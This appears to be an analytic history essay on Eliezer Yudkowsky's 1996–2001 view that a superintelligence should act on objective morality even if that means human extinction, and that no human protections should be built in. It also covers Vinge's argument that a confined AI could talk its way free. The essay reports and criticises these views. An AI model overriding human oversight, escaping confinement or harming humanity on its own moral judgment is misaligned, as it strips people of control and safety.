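# The early singularitarian belief that a superintelligence should do what is truly right, even if humanity dies

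## The singularitarians of the 1990s and the texts they left

Between 1996 and about 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, held that a machine far more intelligent than any human would discover what is truly right, and should then do it whether or not humanity survived. He set out this view on his web pages and in posts to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. From 2000 on he gave it up for a programme he called Friendly AI, which aimed to design machines that are benevolent towards humans. He is now better known for warning that superintelligent machines could wipe humanity out.

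### Vinge's argument

The early view grew out of an argument by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end soon after. He saw four ways this could happen: a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent, a large network that wakes up together with its users, a computer interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and a biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, so he based his dates on its steady improvement over the previous decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

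Vinge reasoned that once minds greater than human drive progress, it speeds up, and that such minds can make still greater minds, each in less time than the last. He compared the change with the arrival of humans. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, while humans can test it in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests far faster again would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965. He called the first machine smarter than humans the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

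Vinge thought a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that whoever forbids it merely lets someone else have it first. He thought confinement would fail because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters would, over years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. He also expected that built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. People could still influence the initial conditions, but he called the prospects "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening.

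Vinge acknowledged that his prediction might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, he wrote, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might level off before superhuman intelligence emerged. He also had no theory of what a superintelligence ought to do. Near the end of *Technological Singularity*, the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. Yudkowsky adopted Vinge's prediction and added a moral theory.

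The roboticist Hans Moravec and others had already welcomed machine successors for different reasons. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs, which is a reason to accept them whether or not they know what is right.

### The Extropians list and Yudkowsky

The Extropy Institute, a non-profit that Max More and Tom Bell had founded to develop transhumanist ideas, opened its mailing list in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a web page about a new way to browse the old posts, lists among the members the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the programmer Hal Finney, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) traced his movement to this community and remarked on its streak of individualism and open dislike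 of authority.

Some members were skeptical of Vinge's claims. In a September 1998 debate, More granted that machines would reach the human level but doubted that they would then jump to something drastically superhuman. Finney (1998) questioned how unpredictable a superintelligence would be. He suggested that since ants can foresee some of what humans do, humans may be able to foresee some of what greater minds will do.

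Yudkowsky was a teenager when he began to write for this audience. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives his birth date as 11 September 1979. A Wikipedia biography reproduced on the site Margins describes him as self-taught, without high school or formal training in AI, though this is thin evidence for his schooling. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) traced his interest in the Singularity to Vinge's book *True Names*, which he had taken out of the library. He recalled reading the passage about a point where extrapolation breaks down and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

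A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced it to the list on 18 November 1996 as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*).

### The vocabulary

The word Singularity has had several meanings. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) used it to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and elsewhere he also used it for what follows from that creation. A program that outthinks every living scientist would count, but a cure for cancer from a human laboratory would not. He later complained on his website that the term had picked up other connotations, and advised readers to forget the word.

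The *Principles* defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the Singularity is desirable and works to bring it about, for example by writing self-improving software. An economist who only predicts the Singularity does not qualify. An older definition, which Yudkowsky disowned, required only that a person advocate the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. He added the condition that a Singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate awaits most of humanity. Someone who expects the Singularity to exterminate the human race can therefore qualify if he expects to die too.

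A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human's, such as one that finds the open problems of physics as easy as a physicist finds long division. The old posts also call it an "SI", a "post-Singularity entity" or a "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction. Speed alone is not enough. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

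A seed AI is a program that starts out less capable than a human and improves its own design until it exceeds human ability. It might first speed up its code, then redesign its memory, and finally invent abilities that its programmers never gave it. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described this process with three quantities: the computing power available, the program's intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent still.

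Whether this loop runs away depends on how much further intelligence each gain yields. In a simplified version, each unit of intelligence gained yields *r* more units. The total gain is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which is 2 units if *r* is one half and grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Yudkowsky used "Transcend Point" for the stage at which the gains sustain one another and "bottleneck" for a stage at which they dwindle.

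More doubted the jump to superhuman minds. One reason for doubt is that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which Yudkowsky admitted might mark a universal bottleneck. He answered that a much simpler process under genetic control, rather than human intelligence, wires human brains, and that the limits of this process need not apply to a mind that can redesign itself. This weakens one reason for expecting a halt at the human level, but it gives no evidence that *r* reaches 1, and Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right.

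Objective morality means moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants or believes, and moral realism is the philosophical view that such facts exist. If torture is objectively wrong, it remains wrong in a society where everybody approves of it. A common argument against moral facts is that people disagree about them, sometimes to the point of war. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Dyson*, replied that people have also fought wars over whether Jesus was the Son of God, and that this does not show the question has no correct answer. The reply refutes the argument from disagreement but does not establish that moral facts exist. A day later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Subjective Morality*, suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", or superintelligence. This differs from the philosophers' definition unless superintelligences choose as they do because they have discovered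 moral facts that already existed.

Nihilism is the position that nothing has value, so no choice is better than another. For a nihilist, pulling a child out of a pond is no better than walking past. People can easily confuse nihilism with the belief that values are subjective. In the post *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999), another member of the list, protested that his subjective goals were very real goals even though they had value only for him.

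The last pair of terms concerns the link between judging and acting. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily moved to do it, at least a little. For example, someone who sincerely believes he ought to give to famine relief must feel some pull to give. According to motivational externalism, he could believe this and feel no pull. The dispute matters for machines that discover moral truth because, if externalism is true, a machine could learn that killing is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.

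In the 1990s, Yudkowsky used "Externalism" differently from philosophers, to mean the practice of serving goals that are objectively true. An Externalist in his sense who discovered that kindness is the true goal would adopt and pursue it. The view that every sufficiently intelligent mind would do this is closer to what philosophers call internalism than to what they call externalism.

### The texts and their reliability

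Most of the evidence for the early view is Yudkowsky's own writing. His list posts are the most reliable part of it because they are dated and he could not quietly revise them after sending them. Wei Dai, a list member, explained in a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about AI risk, that he had put up a mirror of the old files because the original site blocked search engines.

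The archive is incomplete. Its posts go back to 1996, but Wilson (1994) had already forwarded figures about the list's traffic in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. According to a reader's comment on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the archive of the successor list begins about a year and a half after the old one stops. Yudkowsky's posts also need some caution, because he wrote them during arguments and signed them with the disclaimer "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know." He may have thought of objections that he didn't mention.

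The essays are harder to date, because he went on revising them on his web pages after he had published them.

- November 1996, "Staring into the Singularity". The announcement fixes the date, but the wording is another matter. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, could find no version earlier than one updated in 2000. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, quoted the opening definition of "smartness" two weeks after publication, so that passage at least is original.

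- September 1998, "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, announced a temporary version, about half finished, and listed its contents. He brought out a version 2.0a in May 2000, so an undated passage may belong to either period. The announcement and his own quotations from 1998 are the safest guide to the first version.

- 1998, "Singularity Analysis". Yudkowsky wrote it as a reply to the debate of that September and called it a series of educated guesses. A mirror preserves it with a copyright notice of 1998 and no later one, which makes it good evidence for that year.

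- 1999, the Meaning of Life FAQ. A blog reposted part of Yudkowsky's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) in September 2002 with a note that he had updated it in 2000. The copy breaks off early. An argument in the FAQ may date from either year.

- September 1999 to January 2000, "The Plan to Singularity". Yudkowsky told a Singularitarian mailing list about it in September and published version 1.0 on New Year's Day. The mirrored copy is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001, with notices that much of it is obsolete. The notices concern strategy, such as the plan to build up an open-source AI industry, and the text remains useful for his definitions.

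- 1 January 2000, "The Singularitarian Principles". The surviving copy is a revision of 19 April 2001, and its footnotes are missing. Timelines dates the first release of "Creating Friendly AI" to the day before that revision, and the copy mentions Friendly AI several times. In one passage Yudkowsky looks back in the past tense on a time when he was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. The copy therefore mixes the early view with what replaced it, and no sentence in it is safe evidence for January 2000 without support from elsewhere.

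- April to June 2001, "Creating Friendly AI". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) survives in a later edition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the present name of the organisation he co-founded in 2000. It is strong evidence for the position he moved to and only indirect evidence for the one he left.

- May 2004, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He dated the text himself and joked that it would be out of date within weeks.

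- 2008, the autobiographical essays. Yudkowsky published these on the blog Overcoming Bias to draw lessons from his own mistakes.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays are the fullest account of why he changed his mind. But he wrote them ten years later, after he had rejected the beliefs they describe, and he has even told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. A post from 1997 is therefore better evidence of what he thought in 1997. In the essays he often calls his younger self "Eliezer1997", which can make several years of changing opinion look like one position. By September 1998 he was already writing that he had got large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong, and that he no longer took the ethics of superintelligences as a guarantee of his own survival.

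## What the belief claimed, and what it did not

Yudkowsky spread the early view over many posts and essays. Put together, they make six claims:

1. There may be an objective morality.
2. If there is one, a superintelligence would discover it.
3. The superintelligence would then act on it.
4. What is right may not include the survival of humanity.
5. If it does not, humans should accept their end.
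6. So nobody should build protection for humans into a superintelligence.

### How the claims fit together

The "may" in claim 1 reflects Yudkowsky's uncertainty. In February 1997 he wrote that there was hope for what he called the Meaning of Life, a goal that justifies itself without relying on a further goal. But he thought somebody might have to engineer such a goal, because he could point to nothing in ethics the way one can point to the universe or to conscious experience. Engineering it would require solving two of the hardest problems in philosophy, why anything exists and why there is conscious experience. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless. A superintelligence that became certain of this would stop acting. He left the possibility out of his plans because, if nothing has value, no plan is better than another.

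Yudkowsky was much more confident about claims 2 and 3. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that posthuman minds would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, because he thought arbitrary goals could not survive once a growing mind examined its own reasons. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave an 85% chance that, at least for the kinds of seed AI that humans could design, there is a point beyond which rational goals are certain to win out over arbitrary ones. He thought rational goals were nearly certain to win even if there is no such point.

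Claim 4 only states a possibility and claim 5 is conditional, so a person can hold both and still expect humanity to flourish. Claim 6 is practical advice. When Bostrom wrote that people would want to make sure AIs are kind to humans, Yudkowsky answered that making sure of it would be immoral.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. An optimist could accept claims 1 to 3 but reject claim 4, believing that a superintelligence will find that human life matters. Someone else could believe in moral truth but doubt that every powerful machine will follow it. Bostrom raised this doubt in the same exchange, warning that AIs might not be moral if people built them the wrong way. He added that people would want kind AIs "whether it's moral or not", which is a reason to reject claim 6 even if claims 1 to 3 are true.

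Someone could also grant that human extinction would be best from a neutral point of view and still deny that humans should accept it. Parents have a reason to save their own child that strangers do not share, and humans might have a similar reason to save humanity. Conversely, someone who thinks morality is a fiction could agree that nobody should bother with built-in protection, because a superintelligence would delete it.

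Even Yudkowsky's own design for an AI did not depend on the first claim. In March 1999 he wrote that he had separated his interim goal system from the idea of objective morality. The AI needed to assume only that one option in any choice is "most correct", and a critic could add "to the AI" after that phrase.

The step from the first five claims to the sixth is the weakest. Claim 5 adds little to claim 4 if "right" means what one ought to do all things considered. But claim 6 follows only if superintelligences discover and obey moral truth so reliably that protection would do more harm than good.

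### From 1996 to "Breaker of Dreams"

When Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, he summed up its practical message as an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Four days later he told the list that he expected the Powers to be ethical. They would work out the Meaning of Life, build their motives around it, and drop the instincts evolution had given humans, including the instinct to survive. They would all share one ethical system, so obvious to them that they would have nothing to argue about. If human life had any true meaning, they would know it instantly, and they would upload people (copy their minds into computers) and make them more intelligent.

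That promise was conditional, and on 3 December Yudkowsky said that if human life had no objective meaning, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground humans up for spare atoms. But he believed that human lives do have meaning, partly on faith and partly for reasons he had not published, and he concluded that the Powers would not kill anybody. So within weeks of publishing his first essay, he already accepted the conditional claim that humans should accept their end if it is right.

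By 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for atoms. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that he had taken "the Powers will be ethical" to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself, and he now found it suspicious that his philosophy had suited his wishes so well. He thought that a good philosophy is one that contradicts you. He had once believed that the Powers would erase humanity only if its survival threatened them. Now he accepted that simple efficiency might require it, and that his reward for all his work might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and everyone else.

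In *Singularity Analysis* he explained what had been wrong with his earlier argument. He had said that the Powers would be ethical, but he hadn't had "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant. Without knowing something about what is right, he couldn't get from "the Powers will do what is right" to "the Powers will spare us".

*Breaker of Dreams* also gives reasons for accepting the worst outcome. Every earlier generation has died. Humanity will certainly be dead in a billion years, and before then some generation will have to choose between Singularity and extinction, so there is no point in putting off the choice. And if humanity dies giving birth to something greater, this gives meaning to all the ancestors who died before.

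The first two reasons are weak. A person who will certainly die at ninety still loses a great deal by dying at twenty, and the same is true of a species. Whether to put off the choice depends on whether a later generation would have better odds, which he did not discuss in the post. His argument therefore depends mostly on the last reason, which holds only if the successor really is better, and that raises the first three claims again.

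Yudkowsky added that his dedication to the Singularity was nearly the same for any probability of these outcomes from 0% to 90%. He saw this as an advantage because he could look at the evidence calmly, without needing to distort it. The drawback is that evidence of danger to humans could hardly affect his plans until the danger was almost certain.

A list member who called himself den Otter replied the same day. He thought the post was defeatist, and answered the remark that humans might not die at all with "But we can't rely on that, can we?" He believed that only a handful of people, most of them transhumanists, understood what was coming. He wanted them to acquire wealth, set up a research facility and become the first superintelligences themselves, before any AI, by gradually uploading and enhancing their own minds.

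### The three questions

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky reduced the fate of humanity to three questions about superintelligences, then went through the combinations of answers. The first was whether they still care about efficiency, and so need atoms for something, or have all the power they could want. The second was whether they consider humans valuable. The third was whether, if they do, they would upgrade humans by force.

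| Do they need atoms? | Do they value humans? | Would they force an upgrade? | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Either | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
| Either | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences |
| Either | Yes | No | They live in a simulated world until they grow up |
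| No | No | Does not arise | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or else they keep their atoms and live undisturbed |

The last outcome looks generous for minds that do not value humans, but Yudkowsky reasoned that treating humans well might encourage other species to create superintelligences of their own.

The rules overlap when superintelligences need atoms and also value humans. It might then be more efficient to keep people human even if the superintelligences would force an upgrade, or to change people even if the superintelligences would not force it. Yudkowsky did not say which rule would take precedence. It is also unclear whether becoming a superintelligence counts as survival. Elsewhere in the essay, he considered the possibility that nothing of the old personality remains beyond a certain level of intelligence, although the superintelligences might keep earlier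 versions of a person running as a kind of archive.

Everyone dies in only one of the five rows. Yudkowsky did not calculate the probability of that row, which would be one in four if the first two questions were independent coin flips. He wrote that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that the arguments changed every month, and that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answer. He also thought he didn't need an answer, because he could serve the true goal without knowing what it was.

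The second question is about what superintelligences consider valuable, while the early view is about what is actually valuable. Yudkowsky could treat these as the same question only because he expected superintelligences to be right about this.

### Dying for something better

Yudkowsky's most quoted phrase for the extreme case is "Shiva-Singularity", from *The Singularitarian Principles*, named after the Hindu god of destruction. He wrote that even if everybody somehow knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this Singularity might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He rated it well below what he called Apotheosis, a future of endless growth for every human being. The surviving copy is the April 2001 revision,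 but *Breaker of Dreams* makes the same comparison with ordinary death, so at least the idea belongs to the early view.

The comparison is less favourable to the Shiva-Singularity than it looks, because extinction prevents later generations from living and death from old age does not. The only equivalent case is a war that kills everyone, and that comparison shows only that extinction with a successor is better than extinction without one, which few people would dispute.

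Elsewhere in the *Principles*, Yudkowsky considered a case in which all superintelligences come to serve the same goals, and break humans up for atoms because humans have no value under those goals. Perhaps, he wrote, "the superintelligences are right and we are wrong". If so, humans who became intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and end their own lives. This assumes that enhanced humans, like machines, would be moved by whatever moral truth they discovered.

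In March 1999 Yudkowsky applied the argument to himself. Another member, Michael Lorrey, had asked whether a proposal of his would preserve the altruistic motive for creating a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a "suboptimal" humanity might survive if killing humans would scare other species away from their own Singularities, since the Powers would then have a reason to keep humans alive. He did not know how other species could find out, but suggested that they might have cameras that see through time or might just follow the same logic. He thought that even if only one species in a septillion worked this out, it would be logical to spend an octillionth of the available resources on running humans.

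If a species that gives up its Singularity loses everything it would have achieved, then killing humans reduces the total achievement of all species by one part in a septillion (10²⁴). Keeping humans alive uses one part in an octillion (10²⁷) of the resources, a fraction a thousand times smaller. The Powers in this scenario keep humans alive as an advertisement to others, not because they value them.

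In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, he would kill himself to free up his share of the resources, unless even that small act might scare off another species. With about six billion people alive at the time, his share would have been less than one part in 10³⁶ of the total. A statement in a thought experiment is weak evidence of what someone would do, but this one shows how little a person's survival mattered in the early view if it had no value under the true morality, even when that person was Yudkowsky himself.

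### Neighbouring positions

Yudkowsky wanted people to live and flourish, but only if this was right, a position that a reader could easily mistake for hatred of humanity. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) distinguished between serving the ultimate good and hoping for what it would turn out to be. He hoped for an Apotheosis, with endless growth in mind and strength of personality for every human being. The *Principles* contains the same passage, along with his wish to end poverty, torture and child abuse and to keep his four grandparents alive until the Apotheosis happened. There he also refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good.

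Yudkowsky did not predict extinction with any confidence either. In the reply to Lorrey, he called humanity's treatment at the hands of the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". In *Singularity Analysis* he gave a moderate probability to superintelligences leaving the universe altogether and hardly touching the Earth. In January 2000 den Otter, a critic, argued that, without hard data, one must assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!" and asked what had changed den Otter's mind. Den Otter had not changed his mind. He replied that he personally put the chance much higher than 50% and had used the lower figure to avoid controversy, so he was more confident than Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone.

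Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about humanity's overall prospects. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, but he was thinking of the danger that a nanotechnology war would come before any superintelligence. That danger was his main reason for hurrying to build one.

The early view was also not a plan to fill the universe with pleasure. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called the experience of pleasure the most plausible candidate for an objective good, or at least the best argument that there is one. Someone who feels pleasure seems to know directly that it is good. But he named it only as a candidate, right after saying he had no idea what the true goal was.

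The difference shows in how Yudkowsky would have built an AI. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs with the same architecture. The first, which he assigned to Bostrom, starts with the goal "maximize joy", an idea he took from the philosopher David Pearce. Its designer has given no justification for the goal and has switched off the machinery that checks justifications, at least for initial goals. The second AI, his own, has an interim goal system and no given goal. Both might end up producing pleasure if it is the true good, but if it is not, the first AI has no way to find out.

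Yudkowsky also denied that he was pursuing his own satisfaction. In September 1999 den Otter argued that emotions give life meaning. If creating a superintelligence is worth 10 emotional points to Yudkowsky and then kills him, den Otter said, he ends up with those 10 points plus whatever he had earned before, but if he uploads himself and lives forever, he earns an infinite number. Yudkowsky answered that the first scenario was worth 20 points to him and the second was worth 5. He added that if earning points really were the objective meaning of life, it would still be rational to build a superintelligence, which would follow the same logic and try to earn an infinite number.

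Three days later he defended his scoring with an example. Suppose a surgeon rewires your brain so that serving him makes you tremendously happy. You would not now value that future above the pleasure of eating ice cream, even though you would be far more satisfied in that future. People therefore do not always value a future by how satisfied they would be in it. He said his own goal was "doing whatever is rationally correct", rather than emotional satisfaction.

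The example is a good answer to the claim that everyone must want as much satisfaction as possible, but it does not show that anything is objectively correct. Den Otter could accept that Yudkowsky cared more about truth than happiness and still insist that this was a subjective preference.

Yudkowsky did not prefer machines to humans as such. In the Meaning of Life FAQ, he wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors", and either would do. In November 1999 he counted human-level AIs, genetically engineered geniuses and people with computers attached to their brains all as "us". He thought they all reasoned in much the same way and would share the same fate when the Powers arrived.

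He also told den Otter that if AI-based Powers are hostile, Powers that had once been human almost certainly will be too. He said he might have chosen gradual uploading if he had thought it practically possible. In an unpublished part of "Coding a Transhuman AI", he wrote that he trusted an AI more than a human with the same power, because an AI would lack the political emotions that humans have evolved. But that is a claim about which mind would choose better, and it gives no extra value to being a machine. This separates him from Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs.

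### A superintelligence that is wrong

Suppose a superintelligence mistakenly concludes that killing everyone is right, and does it. On the early view this is a catastrophe, because humans should accept their end only if it really is right.

This verdict assumes that moral facts are independent of what a superintelligence believes, so it can get them wrong. Yudkowsky once suggested on the list that objective morality is just whatever a superintelligence chooses. If so, the case is impossible, but the claim that a superintelligence acts rightly becomes trivial and gives nobody a reason to die for its choices. The early view has moral force only if moral facts are independent, and then a superintelligence could be mistaken about them.

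Yudkowsky accepted that an AI could make mistakes. In March 1999 he wrote that it "will still be fallible" and should take precautions, such as having a human look over any tampering with its goal system. Human review helps while an AI is young and people can still follow its reasoning. For a mature superintelligence, he relied on the claim that it would find the truth. In *Singularity Analysis*, he called it only "very slightly plausible" that such a mind could end up with essentially arbitrary goals, and he warned that trying to program goals into one was "incredibly dangerous".

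The victims could not tell a mistaken extinction from a justified one, because the superintelligence's reasons are assumed to be beyond human understanding. In practice, anyone willing to accept a justified extinction would have to accept any extinction a superintelligence decided on. Built-in protection for humanity would prevent a mistaken extinction, but it would also prevent a justified one.

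Which risk is worse depends on the odds and the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a superintelligence that decides to kill everyone is right. Let *G* be what the world gains if it goes ahead and is right, and *L* what the world loses if it goes ahead and is wrong. Leaving out the protection is better only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If *p* is 80%, the gain has to be more than a quarter of the loss. If *p* is 10%, it has to be more than nine times the loss. So the advice to build in no protection depends on a high *p* as well as on the first five claims. Yudkowsky's *p* was high because he was confident that superintelligences would discover and obey moral truth.

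The superintelligence might also be mistaken because there is no moral truth to find. To a nihilist, nothing would be lost. But to someone like Fabulich, who held that subjective goals are real goals, everything anybody cared about would be lost for the sake of something that did not exist. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that if there is no objective morality, Apotheosis is the meaning he would choose. That sentence comes just after a mention of Friendly AI, so it may well belong to his later thinking.

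### How many people shared it

Few people on the list seem to have agreed with Yudkowsky. The most direct evidence is a message of 17 March 2000, whose sender's name is missing from the archived copy. Another member, Xiaoguang Li, had summarized Yudkowsky's position as the hope that morality is part of the deep structure of reality, which would give a superintelligence some chance of sparing humanity. The sender corrected this summary, writing that Yudkowsky believed in such a morality but not that it necessarily had anything to do with human ideas of right and wrong. In his view, if a moral Power wiped humans out, that would have been the right thing to do. The sender had not heard of anyone else who found this comforting, and wrote that "virtually no one here beyond Eliezer" believed in absolute morality and that most members thought the idea incoherent.

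This is one person's impression, and members who agreed with Yudkowsky may have kept quiet. But it fits the exchanges with people who spoke up. Bostrom wanted AIs to be kind to humans whether or not that was moral, den Otter thought all value was subjective, and Fabulich also defended subjective goals.

A person could be a Singularitarian, wanting the Singularity and working for it, while rejecting all six claims. Yudkowsky put the Shiva-Singularity among what he called the "descriptive" principles, which Singularitarians were free to reject. The surviving posts are good evidence that he held the early view, but they do not show that Singularitarians as a group did.

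## Why a superintelligence was expected to find moral truth and obey it

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do what is right because he accepted the convergence claim. This is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same true goals and act on them, whatever goals they started with. His fullest argument for it, in *Singularity Analysis*, has three premises and a conclusion:

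1. Moral questions are questions of truth.
2. A more intelligent mind finds more of the truth.
3. When a mind redesigns itself, true goals survive and arbitrary ones fade.
4. So a superintelligence ends up acting on true goals.

### The argument from redesign

Yudkowsky imagined an AI with some arbitrary goals, which somebody has imposed on it, and some rational goals, which have reasons behind them. The AI keeps rewriting itself by changing its architecture and its picture of the world and adding new modules, and after each change its goals have to fit with everything else. He thought this process would strengthen the rational goals because they agree with reality and with the rest of the mind. An arbitrary goal is supported only by itself. He wrote that if it fades out at a single stage, it will not come back, just as a piece of circular logic will not.

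Suppose, using invented numbers, that each time a mind redesigns itself, it has a 1% chance of losing any given goal. An arbitrary goal then has a 99% chance of surviving one redesign, but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A true goal is just as easy to lose, but the mind can discover it again. If each redesign has a 20% chance of rediscovering a lost true goal, the mind will have that goal about 95% of the time in the long run (0.20 ÷ 0.21). For Yudkowsky's argument to work, the risk of losing an arbitrary goal must not shrink too fast as the mind gets better at redesigning itself, and a mind that discovers a true goal must also adopt it.

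His 85% estimate was only that there is a point beyond which rational goals are certain to win, and he could not say where it lies. He made fun of people who expected to keep enjoying chocolate after the Singularity. He argued that this would require an inconsistent set of desires to win against superintelligent goals at every stage of redesign. He did not expect the result to be an emotionless robot. Emotion and reasoning are separate in humans because they evolved under different pressures, and a redesigned mind might merge them or divide them differently.

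His evidence from human life was that slightly more intelligent people have a long tradition of replacing evolution's goals with their own. This is weak evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people now use contraception, but most people never wanted many descendants in the first place. They wanted sex, love and comfort, and still do. The example shows that a mind can fail to share the "purpose" of the process that made it, but not that minds give up their own goals for truer ones.

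In August 1999 Xiaoguang Li, who had read *Singularity Analysis*, suggested on the list that if the most stable goals are the most rational, a superintelligence might settle on suicide. Li reasoned that almost any random action brings an entity closer to destruction, so a mind that wanted to die would find nearly everything it did useful. Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing only that rational systems are more stable than irrational ones, not that stable systems are rational. He compared Li's goal to a calculator that gives 4 as the answer to every sum, which is simpler than a real calculator but wrong. He thought that some goals are true in the way that facts about the universe are true, and that any rational system will arrive at them, just as it will conclude that light travels at 186,000 miles per second.

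This reply concedes that irrational systems can be stable too, so a mind might settle on a false goal and keep it, as the broken calculator keeps answering 4. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because a system built to produce a particular set of goals needs special-purpose code for special cases, and complicated systems are less stable. That is a reasonable worry about a goal like "protect humans", which needs a definition of "human" and probably a long list of exceptions, but it applies much less to a goal like calculating the digits of pi, which a programmer can specify in a few lines.

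The comparison with light also has a problem. A radar signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. A mind that believed light was half as fast would expect the echo after 5.1 seconds, and its mistake would spoil any plan that involved radio, whatever the plan was for. A false goal doesn't cause errors like this, because a mind that wants paperclips can make them and have all its predictions come true. So every capable mind has a reason to correct its physics, but it is hard to see what would make it correct its goals.

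### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom objected to the convergence claim in a December 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky (1998) on the list. He pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could tell good from bad, but he thought whether it acted on this knowledge would depend on how much weight it gave to morality. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into it.

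Yudkowsky answered that mistakes in an AI's starting goals may cancel out as it grows, so that it ends up choosing rightly. Or they may compound, so that it becomes both more intelligent and more insane, and nobody can tell where it will end up. He wrote that he hoped and prayed for the first outcome. He left out the possibility that the errors stay as they are. A machine that starts out wanting paperclips could become vastly more intelligent and want them exactly as much as before. He also didn't address Bostrom's distinction, because a machine could correct every error in its moral beliefs and still not care about doing what is right.

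Bostrom's distinction belongs to the debate between motivational internalism and externalism. If externalism is true, the convergence claim requires some source of motivation besides moral knowledge. Yudkowsky seems to have needed internalism, but it guarantees only a little motivation, which may not be enough.

Suppose two machines with the same planning software have to choose where to build a dam to power a paperclip factory. A dam at the mouth of the valley would let the factory make 1,000 tonnes a day but drown 500 villagers. A dam upstream would allow 800 tonnes and drown nobody. Suppose also that drowning the villagers is objectively wrong, and that both machines know this along with all the other facts.

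Machine A gives a plan one point for each tonne of daily output and subtracts 10 for each death. The valley mouth scores 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000 and the upstream site scores 800, so A builds upstream. Machine B counts only the tonnes, so it builds at the valley mouth. B has not made a false prediction or overlooked a better way to make paperclips. Telling B that drowning people is wrong would not change its choice, because B already has that information.

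Now suppose that internalism is true and that B's knowledge makes it slightly reluctant to cause deaths, which subtracts a tenth of a point per death. The valley mouth then scores 950, and B still builds there. B would choose the upstream site only if its reluctance exceeded 0.4 points per death, and its skill in planning doesn't determine how strong that reluctance is.

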